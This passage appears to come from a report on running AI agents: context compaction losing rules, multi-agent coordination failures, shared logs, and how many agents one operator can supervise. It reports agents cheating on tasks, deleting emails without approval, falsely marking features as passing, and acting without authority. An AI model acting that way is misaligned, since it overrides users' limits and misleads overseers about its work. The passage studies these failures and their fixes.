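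Few runs lasted for 30 compactions, so the last figure is uncertain. The number of rules lost also varied widely by model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though all were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

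*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses. The researchers planted a rule in histories that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, compacted them, and found the rule in only 17 per cent of the results on average. Salle and colleagues, by contrast, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 per cent of the users' 269 constraints. Planted rules may be easier to drop because they have little to do with the work around them. But Wang and colleagues also tested rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of those. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models, which probably explains much of the difference.

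The two studies agree more on which rules disappear. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what to touch. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about the process were lost most often. A model can continue the task without such a rule, so a summary focused on the next step is likely to omit it.

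Wang and colleagues then recreated Yue's accident 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 of the sessions afterwards. In 75 sessions, the summary omitted the rule requiring approval. The agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those, but in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule.

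A milder way to save room is to clear old tool results. The harness replaces each one with a short placeholder, which keeps the record that the agent made the call. Anthropic recommends this for results the agent can fetch again. Some can't be recovered, such as the output of a test on code that has since changed. On a standard set of programming problems, placeholders worked as well as summaries and cost less. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that comparison left the original instructions in place, so neither could lose the rules.

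Saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where it is may not make compaction harmless. When Salle and colleagues tried this, it didn't raise scores on any of their benchmarks. One problem is that an agent has little reason to search the file for a rule it doesn't know is missing.

### An illustration: one rule and ten compactions

Suppose each compaction keeps the auditors' rule with probability 0.95, independently of the others. To be there after ten compactions, the rule has to survive every one of them, and the probability of that is

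0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each summary has a 0.95 chance of keeping a given rule, the chance that the rule survives twenty summaries is about 0.36. The model writes each summary from a history that begins with the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back unless someone restates it.

Now suppose the rule is in a permanent file, and the probability that the agent rereads the file after each compaction is again 0.95. The agent then has a 0.95 probability of having the rule after the tenth compaction, even if every summary leaves it out. The probability that it reads the file all ten times is still only 0.60, but a missed reading matters only until the next compaction, while a rule lost from the summary stays lost. Over the ten stretches of work that follow the compactions, the agent has the rule for an average of 9.5 with the file and 7.6 without it. If the harness inserts the file automatically,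 the agent has the rule every time.

Real losses don't follow such a simple pattern. In the cheating experiment, about 31 per cent of the rules were missing after the first compaction, and 36 per cent remained after ten. If every compaction had removed the same share of what was left, only about 3 per cent would have remained. The average probably combines models that restate the rules in nearly every summary with models that drop them almost at once.

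Wang and colleagues tested an automatic version of the permanent file. A small model read each message from the user and copied any rules into a separate list, which the harness attached to every compacted history. The list kept over 90 per cent of the rules. The researchers then gave the main model pairs of actions, one of which broke the rule. The model chose the one that followed the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list and about 54 per cent of the time without it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

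An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When the researchers restated the rule after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. Emptying an inbox is hard to undo, so it is safer to withhold the delete tool until the operator has approved the list of emails to delete.

### Notes, progress logs and tests

Notes in a file outlast both compaction and the session. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes a Claude agent that played Pokémon and used notes to track its objectives and the areas it had explored over thousands of steps. Notes contain only what the agent thought worth writing down, so they omit anything whose importance became clear only later. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI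 Alignment director*. If the rule had been there from the start, compacting the chat would have mattered much less.

Notes can also lose their origin. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes memory systems that keep a claim but drop the limits on its use when they condense their entries. For example, "a customer says refunds over £500 are fine" might become "refunds over £500 are fine". This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model that researchers tested. Labelling each entry with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The sales-report note would benefit from a similar label giving the auditors' name and the date the audit ends.

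A progress log records what each session did. In Anthropic's 2025 harness for long coding projects, the first agent created a progress file, a list of features and a script to start the program. In each later session, an agent read the progress file and the Git history, chose one feature, built it, tested it and recorded the result. Agents were limited to one feature per session because earlier agents had tried to do everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. A log preserves the order of events, and the reasons for decisions if the agent includes them. But an entry recording that a feature works may be outdated, because a later change may have broken the feature.

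Tests can catch this, because a later agent can rerun them. The feature list in Anthropic's harness worked partly like a test suite. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, it had more than 200 entries, and the coding agent could change only the field that recorded whether a feature passed, so it couldn't make the project look finished by rewriting the requirements. Some agents still marked features as passing without trying them properly.

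For the sales report, the programmer could add a test that fails if a closed account is missing. Any future agent that left one out and ran the tests would then see the failure, even if it had never read the auditors' rule. But the test doesn't explain the reason for the rule. After the audit ends, an agent that sees the test fail may put the closed accounts back, unless someone has removed the test or written in it why it exists. Tests also cover only what someone thought to check, so they are much more useful for totals in a report than for the tone of a help page.

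### Starting again from a written handoff

The harness can also end the session and start a new one with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps, instead of compacting the history. Anthropic adopted this method because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Starting with a fresh window solved this problem, which compaction alone had not done.

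A new session starts without the old one's outdated test results and mistakes, but it also lacks anything else the handoff leaves out. If the old agent spent an hour on an approach that failed and didn't mention it, the new one may try it again. Writing and reading the handoff also takes time and tokens. Still, Laban and Hayashi's results give operators a reason to restart an agent rather than correct it a tenth time, since models did better when they received the whole task in one message than when they received it in pieces.

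The restarts may already be less necessary. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending its work too early, so Anthropic removed them and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how a harness built around a model's weaknesses becomes outdated when the model improves. An operator who set up such restarts in 2025 may no longer need them.

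### Subagents as a way to save room

An agent can also leave the reading to subagents, as with the forty files in the login problem. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026). The lead agent then compacts its own history less often, so its original instructions stay intact longer. Salle and colleagues left a comparison between subagents and the best forms of compaction for future work.

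As in compaction, the lead agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless it suspects there was more to find and asks again. The lead agent can also leave facts out of its instructions to a subagent. If it doesn't mention the auditors, a subagent looking for ways to speed up the sales report may well recommend leaving out the closed accounts.

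## How agents share context with one another and with the operator

Shared context is the information that each agent in a group has in its context window and can expect the others to have and act on.

The two agents working on the login page could easily lack such a fact. Computers can store an accented letter in two forms, so the agent on the password ticket makes the program compare each password twice, once in each form. The other agent makes the program lock an account after five failed comparisons. Each change passes its own tests. After the merge, however, every wrong password counts as two failures, so the program locks customers out on their third mistake instead of their fifth.

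Both agents had the same general instructions, but those couldn't cover decisions the agents had yet to make. A shared notes file might have helped. The password agent could have written there that the program now compares every password twice, but the other agent would have learned this only by reopening the file, which it might have last read an hour earlier. The password agent also couldn't have counted on the lock working properly until it heard from the other agent that it had accounted for the change.

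People in conversation deal with this by waiting for a sign that the other person has understood, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call grounding. *PARLEY* (2026) tested agents on cooperative puzzles in which they had different information, and classed 17.4 per cent of their failures as grounding failures. In one puzzle, an agent named a pink flip-flop as a missing item, learned that this was wrong, and named it again. Agents can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In another puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool.

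### Cognition's argument against multi-agent systems

The company Cognition makes a coding agent called Devin. In June 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan advised developers against dividing work among agents. The argument of Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, has four steps:

1. An agent's actions carry decisions that it doesn't state, such as which style to follow or how to treat an unusual case.
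2. Agents working at the same time don't see each other's actions, so they don't see these decisions either.
3. The task description doesn't settle every decision in advance, so the agents will sometimes decide differently.
4. Whoever combines the results then has parts that rest on conflicting assumptions.

In Yan's example, a lead agent has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. One misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. To prevent such misunderstandings, Yan proposes giving each subagent the full history of the work so far, since any detail may affect how to interpret the task. But the bird and the background may still have different visual styles, because the subagents choose their styles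 at the same time.

He recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with compaction if the job is very long. He also considered letting agents talk through their differences, as engineers do, but thought the models of 2025 couldn't do this reliably enough.

The premises are hard to dispute, and all of them hold for the login agents. But they don't show how often unstated decisions clash or how much damage results, and Yan offered experience rather than measurements.

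### Two agents in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both. Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the pairs' success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful and broke explicit promises.

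Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 85 of their tasks, which they call contradictory, the two requests lead to incompatible edits of the same code, although one carefully written version can satisfy both. In another 70, which they call complementary, the agents have to agree on an interface, the form in which one piece of code passes data to another. Without that agreement, one agent may write a function that returns a plain list when the other agent's code expects a table of named entries.

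| Who does the work | Success on contradictory requests | Success on complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished code, succeeded in around half of the tasks. When agents worked simultaneously, telling them about each other made little difference. Giving them a shared file or a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss from working simultaneously, and used more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right subject, but they often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

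Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks in which the two requests interact, and the reference solutions conflict in 77 per cent of the tasks that Khatua and colleagues used. The experiments therefore measure how much harm conflicting decisions do, not how often two ordinary tickets conflict. As a precaution, a programmer who can see that two of her own tickets touch the same code can give both to one agent, though in a large company the requests may come from developers who have never heard of each other.

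### Ways around the problem

Yan's argument applies mainly to agents that write, because a subagent that only reads makes few decisions that other work has to match. Yan accepted this exception from the start and pointed to Claude Code, whose subagents at the time usually answered questions for the main agent and never worked in parallel with it.

The operator can also settle a decision before the agents start. One sentence in both login tickets, defining a failed attempt as one submitted form, would have prevented the early lockouts. But before anyone has looked at the code, it is hard to know which decisions need settling.

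*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) suggests that careful design can greatly improve a team's results. On a test that required long plans and close tracking of intermediate results, GPT-5 scored 57.0 per cent with the simple method of attempting each question several times and taking the most common answer. Automatic methods of organising a team added at most 6 points and cost nearly twice as much. A team that experts designed for the test scored 96.5 per cent and cost about as much as the simple method. Part of that gain presumably came from the experts' knowledge of the test. The result is some evidence against Mollick's view that models can now organise themselves, although GPT-5 is more than a year old.

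Passing on full histories helps when an agent might misread its task, but it fills the context window and can't show a choice that another agent is making at the same time. Full histories are more useful when one agent consults another. Cognition let a small, cheap model ask a stronger one for advice, and found that sending the small model's whole history worked better than sending a selection, which might omit something important.

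Cognition has partly changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that some multi-agent systems now work well, mostly ones in which a single agent does all the writing and the others give advice. According to Cognition's own figures for its products, its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58 per cent of them are severe.

Agents sometimes work better with less shared context. The reviewer does best with none of the coding agent's history, which is also how Sumner set up his reviewers for the Bun port. Without the coding agent's justification for the code, it has to work out from the code itself what the program does, and it may question an instruction that the coding agent simply accepted. But it may also object to something the user asked for, so the coding agent, whose context includes the user's requests, has to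 filter the findings.

Cognition now also lets a manager agent split a large job among child agents, which is closer to what Yan had warned against. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little information about, and they acted as if the children had the same information they did. The children didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the others. Cognition says it is still working on each of these problems.

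In April 2026, Yan wrote that he still considered swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, mostly a distraction. He had also noted that the most impressive demonstrations, including Cursor's browser, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. This also applies to the later Navier–Stokes run, which had such a test.

### How teams of agents fail

Multi-agent systems also fail for reasons other than unshared decisions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) set out to classify all the ways they fail. They collected traces, which are full records of runs, from seven systems. Six experts studied 150 traces and built a list of failures from what they found. Experts who labelled the same traces agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then used the final list of 14 kinds of failure to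 label 1,642 traces.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | Repeating a finished step, disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | Failing to ask for clarification, drifting away from the task |
| Verification | about 24% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

These figures come from the October 2025 version. An earlier version, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gave 42, 37 and 21 per cent.

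The study gives Yan's argument only modest support. About a third of the failures arose between agents, but agents withheld information in less than 1 per cent of failures and ignored another agent's input in about 2 per cent. The most common fault, at almost 16 per cent, was repeating a finished step, which an agent working alone can also do. However, the method may undercount the conflicts Yan describes, because someone reading a trace can notice an ignored message more easily than a decision no agent mentioned.

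The shares are rough in other ways. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 failures from GitHub, a site for publishing and discussing code, and judged that 39 fit none of the 14 kinds. Labelling by a model can also miss faults. *MASIF* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro label traces for a different set of faults, and two people then checked 45 of the traces. They found 21 faults that the model had missed, but only five of those turned up in both people's independent checks.

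The original study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seems to be no exact replication with 2026 models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to newer models, but its shares for misalignment and verification add up to almost exactly the original totals, so it is unclear whether the shares are new measurements.

The closest study of current models is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private files, so the setting differs from a group run by one operator. The paper claims only that the failures it describes occur, not how often.

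The study found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Lead agents submitted reports while still waiting for answers. Whether they asked other agents anything depended heavily on whether the task named the documents those agents held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that it had not received an expert's report, although it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Some facts that appeared in messages never reached the records that either side filed.

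### Handoffs, task lists, event streams and decision logs

Groups of agents mostly share information through written records. Each kind of record has its own way of becoming outdated or contradictory.

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff document | The agent or person giving up the task | Whoever takes over | The work changes after the writer finishes, or two handoffs describe the same work differently |
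| Task list | The operator or a lead agent adds tasks, and workers mark them as claimed or finished | Workers looking for a task, and anyone following progress | A crashed agent still holds a task, or a later change breaks finished work |
| Event stream | The harness or the agents, as things happen | Other agents, AI monitors and the operator | Old reports remain beside newer ones that contradict them |
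| Decision log | Usually the lead agent | Every agent in the group | A new decision doesn't cancel the old one, or the reason for a decision no longer applies |

A handoff document is easier to trust if it names the version of the code it describes, because the reader can then check whether the code has changed since.

It helps if claims in a task list expire, so that another agent can take over from one that has crashed. An agent can also record the wrong status from the start. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed agents that recorded a customer's request as pending on the grounds that a tool had returned no records, when they hadn't yet used the tool.

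Entries in an event stream remain accurate as history, but a reader has to work out from them what is true now. If one agent reports at ten o'clock that the tests pass and another reports at eleven that they fail, both entries are correct, but in a long stream an agent may find only the first.

A decision log is shorter than a full record of events because it leaves out routine ones, and it can record the reasons for a choice. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes one in regular use at the workplace messaging company, where agents investigate security alerts. An agent called the Director decides what to ask, several Experts search for evidence, and a Critic reviews what they find.

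The Director keeps a Journal of decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, each labelled with the time and the stage of the investigation. The system puts the current Journal into every agent's prompt, so every agent receives the same account without having to remember to open it, although it may still misread it.

The Critic, which runs on a stronger model, checks the Experts' findings. It looks up the searches that an Expert cites, examines the results and gives each finding a score between 0 and 1. It rated 26 per cent of about 170,000 findings as less than plausible. The Critic then combines its review, the Journal and the previous timeline into a new timeline. It removes duplicates, and when two sources give different times for an event, it prefers the one with stronger evidence. It also lists up to three important gaps for the Director to investigate.

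Slack passes only the Journal, the review and the timeline from one run of an agent to the next, without any message history. Its engineers found that giving agents too little information led to disconnected work, while giving them too much encouraged them to confirm what others already believed. The Critic provides the kind of check that agents never made on their own initiative in the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues.

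The system may still encourage some false agreement. In an edited example that Slack published, a developer had installed some software and set off an alert by accident. At 09:35 the Director wrote in the Journal that the alert was probably false, and at 09:40 it noted that all four Experts agreed. Every agent receives the Journal, so at least some of the Experts had probably read the Director's opinion first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than four independent opinions. The Critic also drops findings that don't fit the wider account, which could remove a true but surprising observation as well as an invented one. Slack believes the investigations are more thorough and trustworthy than those a single agent could produce, but the article doesn't compare the two.

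### An illustration: checking results from an event stream

Suppose the programmer leaves a dozen agents running for a month, looking for ways to speed up the company's software. They all report to one event stream, and by the end they have proposed 120 changes.

An operator can watch the agents' event stream live or review it later. To watch it live, she has to be present and judge each event before she knows what it will lead to. If she reviews it later, she can start from a finished result and trace only the events behind it. But by then she can't stop an agent from doing something harmful, so later review suits work she can still reject, such as proposals, much better than work that takes effect immediately, such as deleting emails.

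The operator also needs to separate infrastructure faults from the agents' behaviour, because the two can look alike in a stream. If an agent falls silent, it may have given up, or its server may have crashed. An operator who confuses the two may spend an afternoon rewriting instructions when the problem is a full disk, or keep restarting a server when the agent has misunderstood its task. Counting crashes as bad decisions would also make the agents seem less capable than they are.

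At 15 minutes each, the 120 proposals would take her 30 hours to review, and far longer if she first had to find the evidence for each one in the stream. The agents could save her time by presenting each claim with its evidence, the steps needed to repeat any test, and a list of the decisions they made. If one login agent had reported that it compared each password twice, and the other that it counted failed comparisons, the programmer could have foreseen the early lockouts before the merge without reading either agent's history.

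## Fan-out: how many agents one person can keep working

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully active while answering their questions as they work. This way of working is more common than that of the operator with 120 proposals, who left her agents alone for a month and reviewed the results afterwards. The idea of fan-out comes from research on robots. Software developers also use the word to mean a lead agent splitting a task among parallel workers, as in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026).

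### Activity time and interaction time

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple equation for a person directing several robots:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after an instruction. It ends when the robot finishes, gets stuck or receives a new instruction. Interaction time is how long the person spends on one robot each time it needs attention.

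A robot may be active for part of the time the person is dealing with it. Olsen and Wood call that share of the interaction time the overlap. Neglect time is how long the robot can then run with no attention at all, so

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time.

A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering it, so its overlap is close to 1, but it can run for almost no time without her. Its activity time is therefore barely longer than its interaction time, and its fan-out is about 1, meaning that one person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands still during a day of setup, so its overlap is 0, but one person can look after many robots because each then runs for months.

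The first equation follows from the second if every agent repeats the same cycle of neglect and interaction. In one cycle, the operator has time to interact with (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time agents, one after another. Each agent is active for a fraction of the cycle, activity time / (neglect time + interaction time). Multiplying the number of agents by this fraction cancels the cycle length and gives the average number of active agents, activity time / interaction time.

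Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes after an instruction and then needs five minutes of the operator's time, with no overlap. Each 25-minute cycle has room for five interactions, so with perfect timing she can look after five agents, four of which are working at any moment while she deals with the fifth. The equation gives 20 / 5 = 4. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define fan-out as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one, which gives five because it includes the agent that has her attention. The two definitions agree when the overlap is complete.

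Now suppose a better model can work for 40 minutes at a stretch but produces twice as much to review, so each interaction takes ten minutes. Fan-out is still four. Running agents longer increases fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time.

A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but also makes it arrive later. The same is true of a slow language model. If each interaction takes five minutes, the operator gets through at most 12 an hour, however many agents she has. To get more done, she has to shorten the interactions or get more good work out of each one.

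The equation also leaves out the mistakes the operator lets through. Neglect time ends when an agent's performance drops below some threshold, and Crandall and colleagues note that a higher threshold means a shorter neglect time. An operator who approves every change after a glance will have a very short interaction time and therefore a high fan-out, even if she misses mistakes.

### What happens during an interaction

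Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The programmer goes through all four when the agent on the sales report stops to ask about closed accounts. She checks her windows to decide which agent needs her first (monitoring and selection). She recalls what the second ticket was about and how far the agent had got (context switching). She works out whether anyone still needs the closed accounts (problem solving), and she types her answer (giving the command).

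In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command took up only a small part of interaction time, so dictating answers instead of typing them would probably not save an operator much. Monitoring and context switching should take longer as the number of agents grows, because there are more windows to check and more tasks to remember. Olsen and Goodrich add that a person can keep only a limited amount of information about each robot in short-term memory. Interaction time is therefore likely to rise with fan-out, although the equation treats it as fixed.

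Most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head, where nobody can time it. Olsen and Wood instead measured activity time and fan-out, then divided the first by the second. They called the result interaction effort because they didn't claim it was an exact time. Calculating one term from the other two can't prove the equation, but it does allow a test, because different kinds of robot with the same controls should have the same interaction effort.

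In the first of these tests, eight people raced to find ten targets in mazes, each with 18 simulated robots. The measure of fan-out was the average number of robots moving at any moment.

| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying to get closer | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
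| Plan | Plans a route around obstacles within its range | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

Activity time more than tripled from the simplest robot to the most capable one, while the differences in interaction effort were not statistically significant. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached a fan-out of 9.09. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised interaction effort by 25 to 46 per cent.

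The equation did less well when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Between the lowest and highest speeds, the number of bouncing robots people kept active fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the effort per robot fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The controls hadn't changed, so each robot seems to have taken more effort when people had more of them to track, as one would expect from the four parts of interaction time.

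Fan-out also depended on how hard people tried. In early trials, some of the paid students made little effort, and videos showed that they could easily have handled more robots. Fan-out was much higher in the races, which offered cash prizes. A programmer who directs agents all day may not be able to keep up that pace.

### The plateau and task saturation

As a person takes on more robots, the group's performance should rise until her attention runs out. Olsen and Wood call the level where performance stops rising the fan-out plateau. Adding robots beyond that point doesn't improve performance, and can reduce it if they keep drawing her attention.

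Performance can also level off because the job has no use for more robots, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. Olsen and Goodrich attribute this to either too little work, as when three robots chase two targets, or too little room. When all the robots in the maze experiments started in one corner, they got in each other's way, and few were moving until the researchers spread them around the edge.

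The five tickets, for example, left too little for a fourth agent to do. When extra agents don't help, the operator can usually tell which limit she has reached. If the agents are waiting for her, she has reached the plateau, and if they have nothing to do, the job is saturated.

### Waiting for the operator

For perfect timing, the five agents would have to stop exactly five minutes apart. In practice, two will stop at the same time while she is reading a third agent's work, and an hour later none will be waiting for her.

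A standard model from queueing theory shows what this costs. Suppose working periods average 20 minutes and interactions average five, and both are exponentially distributed. This means that short periods are common, a few are very long, and an agent that has already run for half an hour is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. The operator deals with agents in the order in which they stop. If she has *N* agents, the probability that *n* of them have stopped is proportional to

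*N*! / (*N* − *n*)! × (5/20)ⁿ.

The probability that no agent has stopped is the share of time she is free. The average number of active agents is then four times the share of time she is busy.

| Agents | Active | Waiting | Operator busy | Average wait before an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 55% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 69% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 80% | 6 minutes |
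| 6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 88% | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 97% | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 4.0 | 7.0 | almost 100% | 35 minutes |

(The agents that are neither active nor waiting are the ones she is dealing with.)

With five agents, an average of 3.2 are active instead of four. Going from five to eight raises the average by only 0.7 and leaves her almost no free time. Another four agents add practically nothing except waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several earlier studies that found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, she should stop at four agents.

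The model assumes that she never takes a break, that the agents are independent, and that an interaction takes as long with twelve agents as with three. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If each interaction takes seven minutes instead of five with eight agents, because she has more to remember, the number of active agents falls from 3.9 to 2.8, which she could match with only four agents.

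It also assumes that the agents are alike. For mixed groups, Crandall and colleagues suggest checking whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Suppose three agents can run for 40, 30 and 10 minutes and then need 15, 10 and 5 minutes of attention. Going by the averages, one operator should be able to handle all three. But the third agent stops after 10 minutes, and the other two may occupy the operator for 25, so the third will often stand idle.

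The order in which an operator handles agents' requests also matters. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) developed a scheduling method that favours tasks that soon let a robot return to working on its own. In simulations, robots spent less time idle under this method than when they were handled in order of arrival. If one agent needs a one-minute answer and another a 20-minute review, answering the question first delays the review by a minute, while the reverse order delays the answer by 20. A more urgent task can still take priority. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that late attention to a high-priority task can be catastrophic. An agent that is about to change customer records should therefore come before both.

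Mau and Cummings appear to disagree about what the fan-out equation means. Cummings and Mitchell treat it as an ideal that real operators fall short of, whereas Mau concludes that in practice the largest manageable team is at least as big as the equation predicts. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as managing a team. In the table, adding a sixth agent still raises the number of active agents, because the first five leave some of the operator's time unused, but every agent then waits longer.

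A drone that waits for orders may fly into danger, but a coding agent that has stopped does almost no immediate harm, which is a good reason to run a few more coding agents than the equation gives. The delay causes problems later, when a branch has sat unread all afternoon, the code it was based on has changed, and the operator has forgotten why she asked for it.

### Problems the operator doesn't notice

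In the queueing model the operator always knows which agents have stopped. Cummings and Mitchell examined what happens when she doesn't. They added waiting time to the equation used by Crandall and colleagues:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time).

Waiting time here is the time a vehicle spends in a queue plus the time before the operator notices that it needs her. If agents work alone for the usual 20 minutes and need the usual 5 minutes of attention, but also wait one minute in the queue and four minutes unnoticed, fan-out drops from five to three.

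Twelve people, most of them with flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. They had one of four kinds of help:

- a table of the schedule
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

The average interaction took 82 seconds and the average wait in a queue 35 seconds. Unnoticed problems lasted an average of 264 seconds and accounted for 63 per cent of all delay in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones, counting the interactions themselves as delay. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, and by 36 per cent even when the computer did the firing.

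Unexpectedly, people who received the suggestions kept adjusting the schedule to avoid busy periods later, and lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. In the harder sessions, they took significantly longer to notice problems than people whose computer did the firing.

Only three people used each kind of help, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. The formula arguably also exaggerates the effect of queues, because when one drone waits while the operator is busy with another, it counts those minutes twice. But queues were the smallest part of the delay, so this objection doesn't undermine the main finding.

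A programmer can easily avoid some of these delays by having the harness play a sound when an agent stops. The sound won't help when an agent keeps working on the wrong thing. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish sudden failures from gradual ones, such as a navigation system that slowly drifts off course. An agent that misreads its ticket fails gradually. It keeps editing files and running tests, so any display that counts active agents will include it.

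### What the agent can do and what its operator believes

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a goal and timed it until it stopped. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. People saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early, or didn't trust it with a distant goal and gave it a nearer one. So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time.

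*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a flaw in the concept of neglect time, which confuses how long a robot can operate by itself with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grows. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people managed, and the new model was more accurate.

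In the running example, overestimating or underestimating how long agents can work can reduce fan-out. The agents can work for 20 minutes. If the operator expects them to go wrong after ten, she interrupts each one after ten minutes of work and spends five minutes on it, so she can handle only three agents, two of them active at a time. If she expects them to last 40 minutes and gets no signal when they stop, each of her five agents works for only 20 of every 45 minutes, and on average about 2.2 are active.

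A better model therefore doesn't raise fan-out by itself. The operator has to learn what the new model can do, and until then she may check it as often as the old one. The experienced Claude Code users who let the agent act without approving each step may have learned that it was more capable than they first thought. But trust can grow faster than the agent's ability, and *Fan-Out Revisited* gives no reason to think that more trust is always better.

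### One person and a hundred vehicles

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" and reports on a November 2021 field exercise for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. At an army training site with streets and buildings, one person at a time commanded small drones and ground robots that searched for hostile forces and a target. In one session, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles.

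The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the site. The first groups of vehicles went out according to a plan made beforehand. After that, the commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as "survey this building." Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes and tried to get around each other without help.

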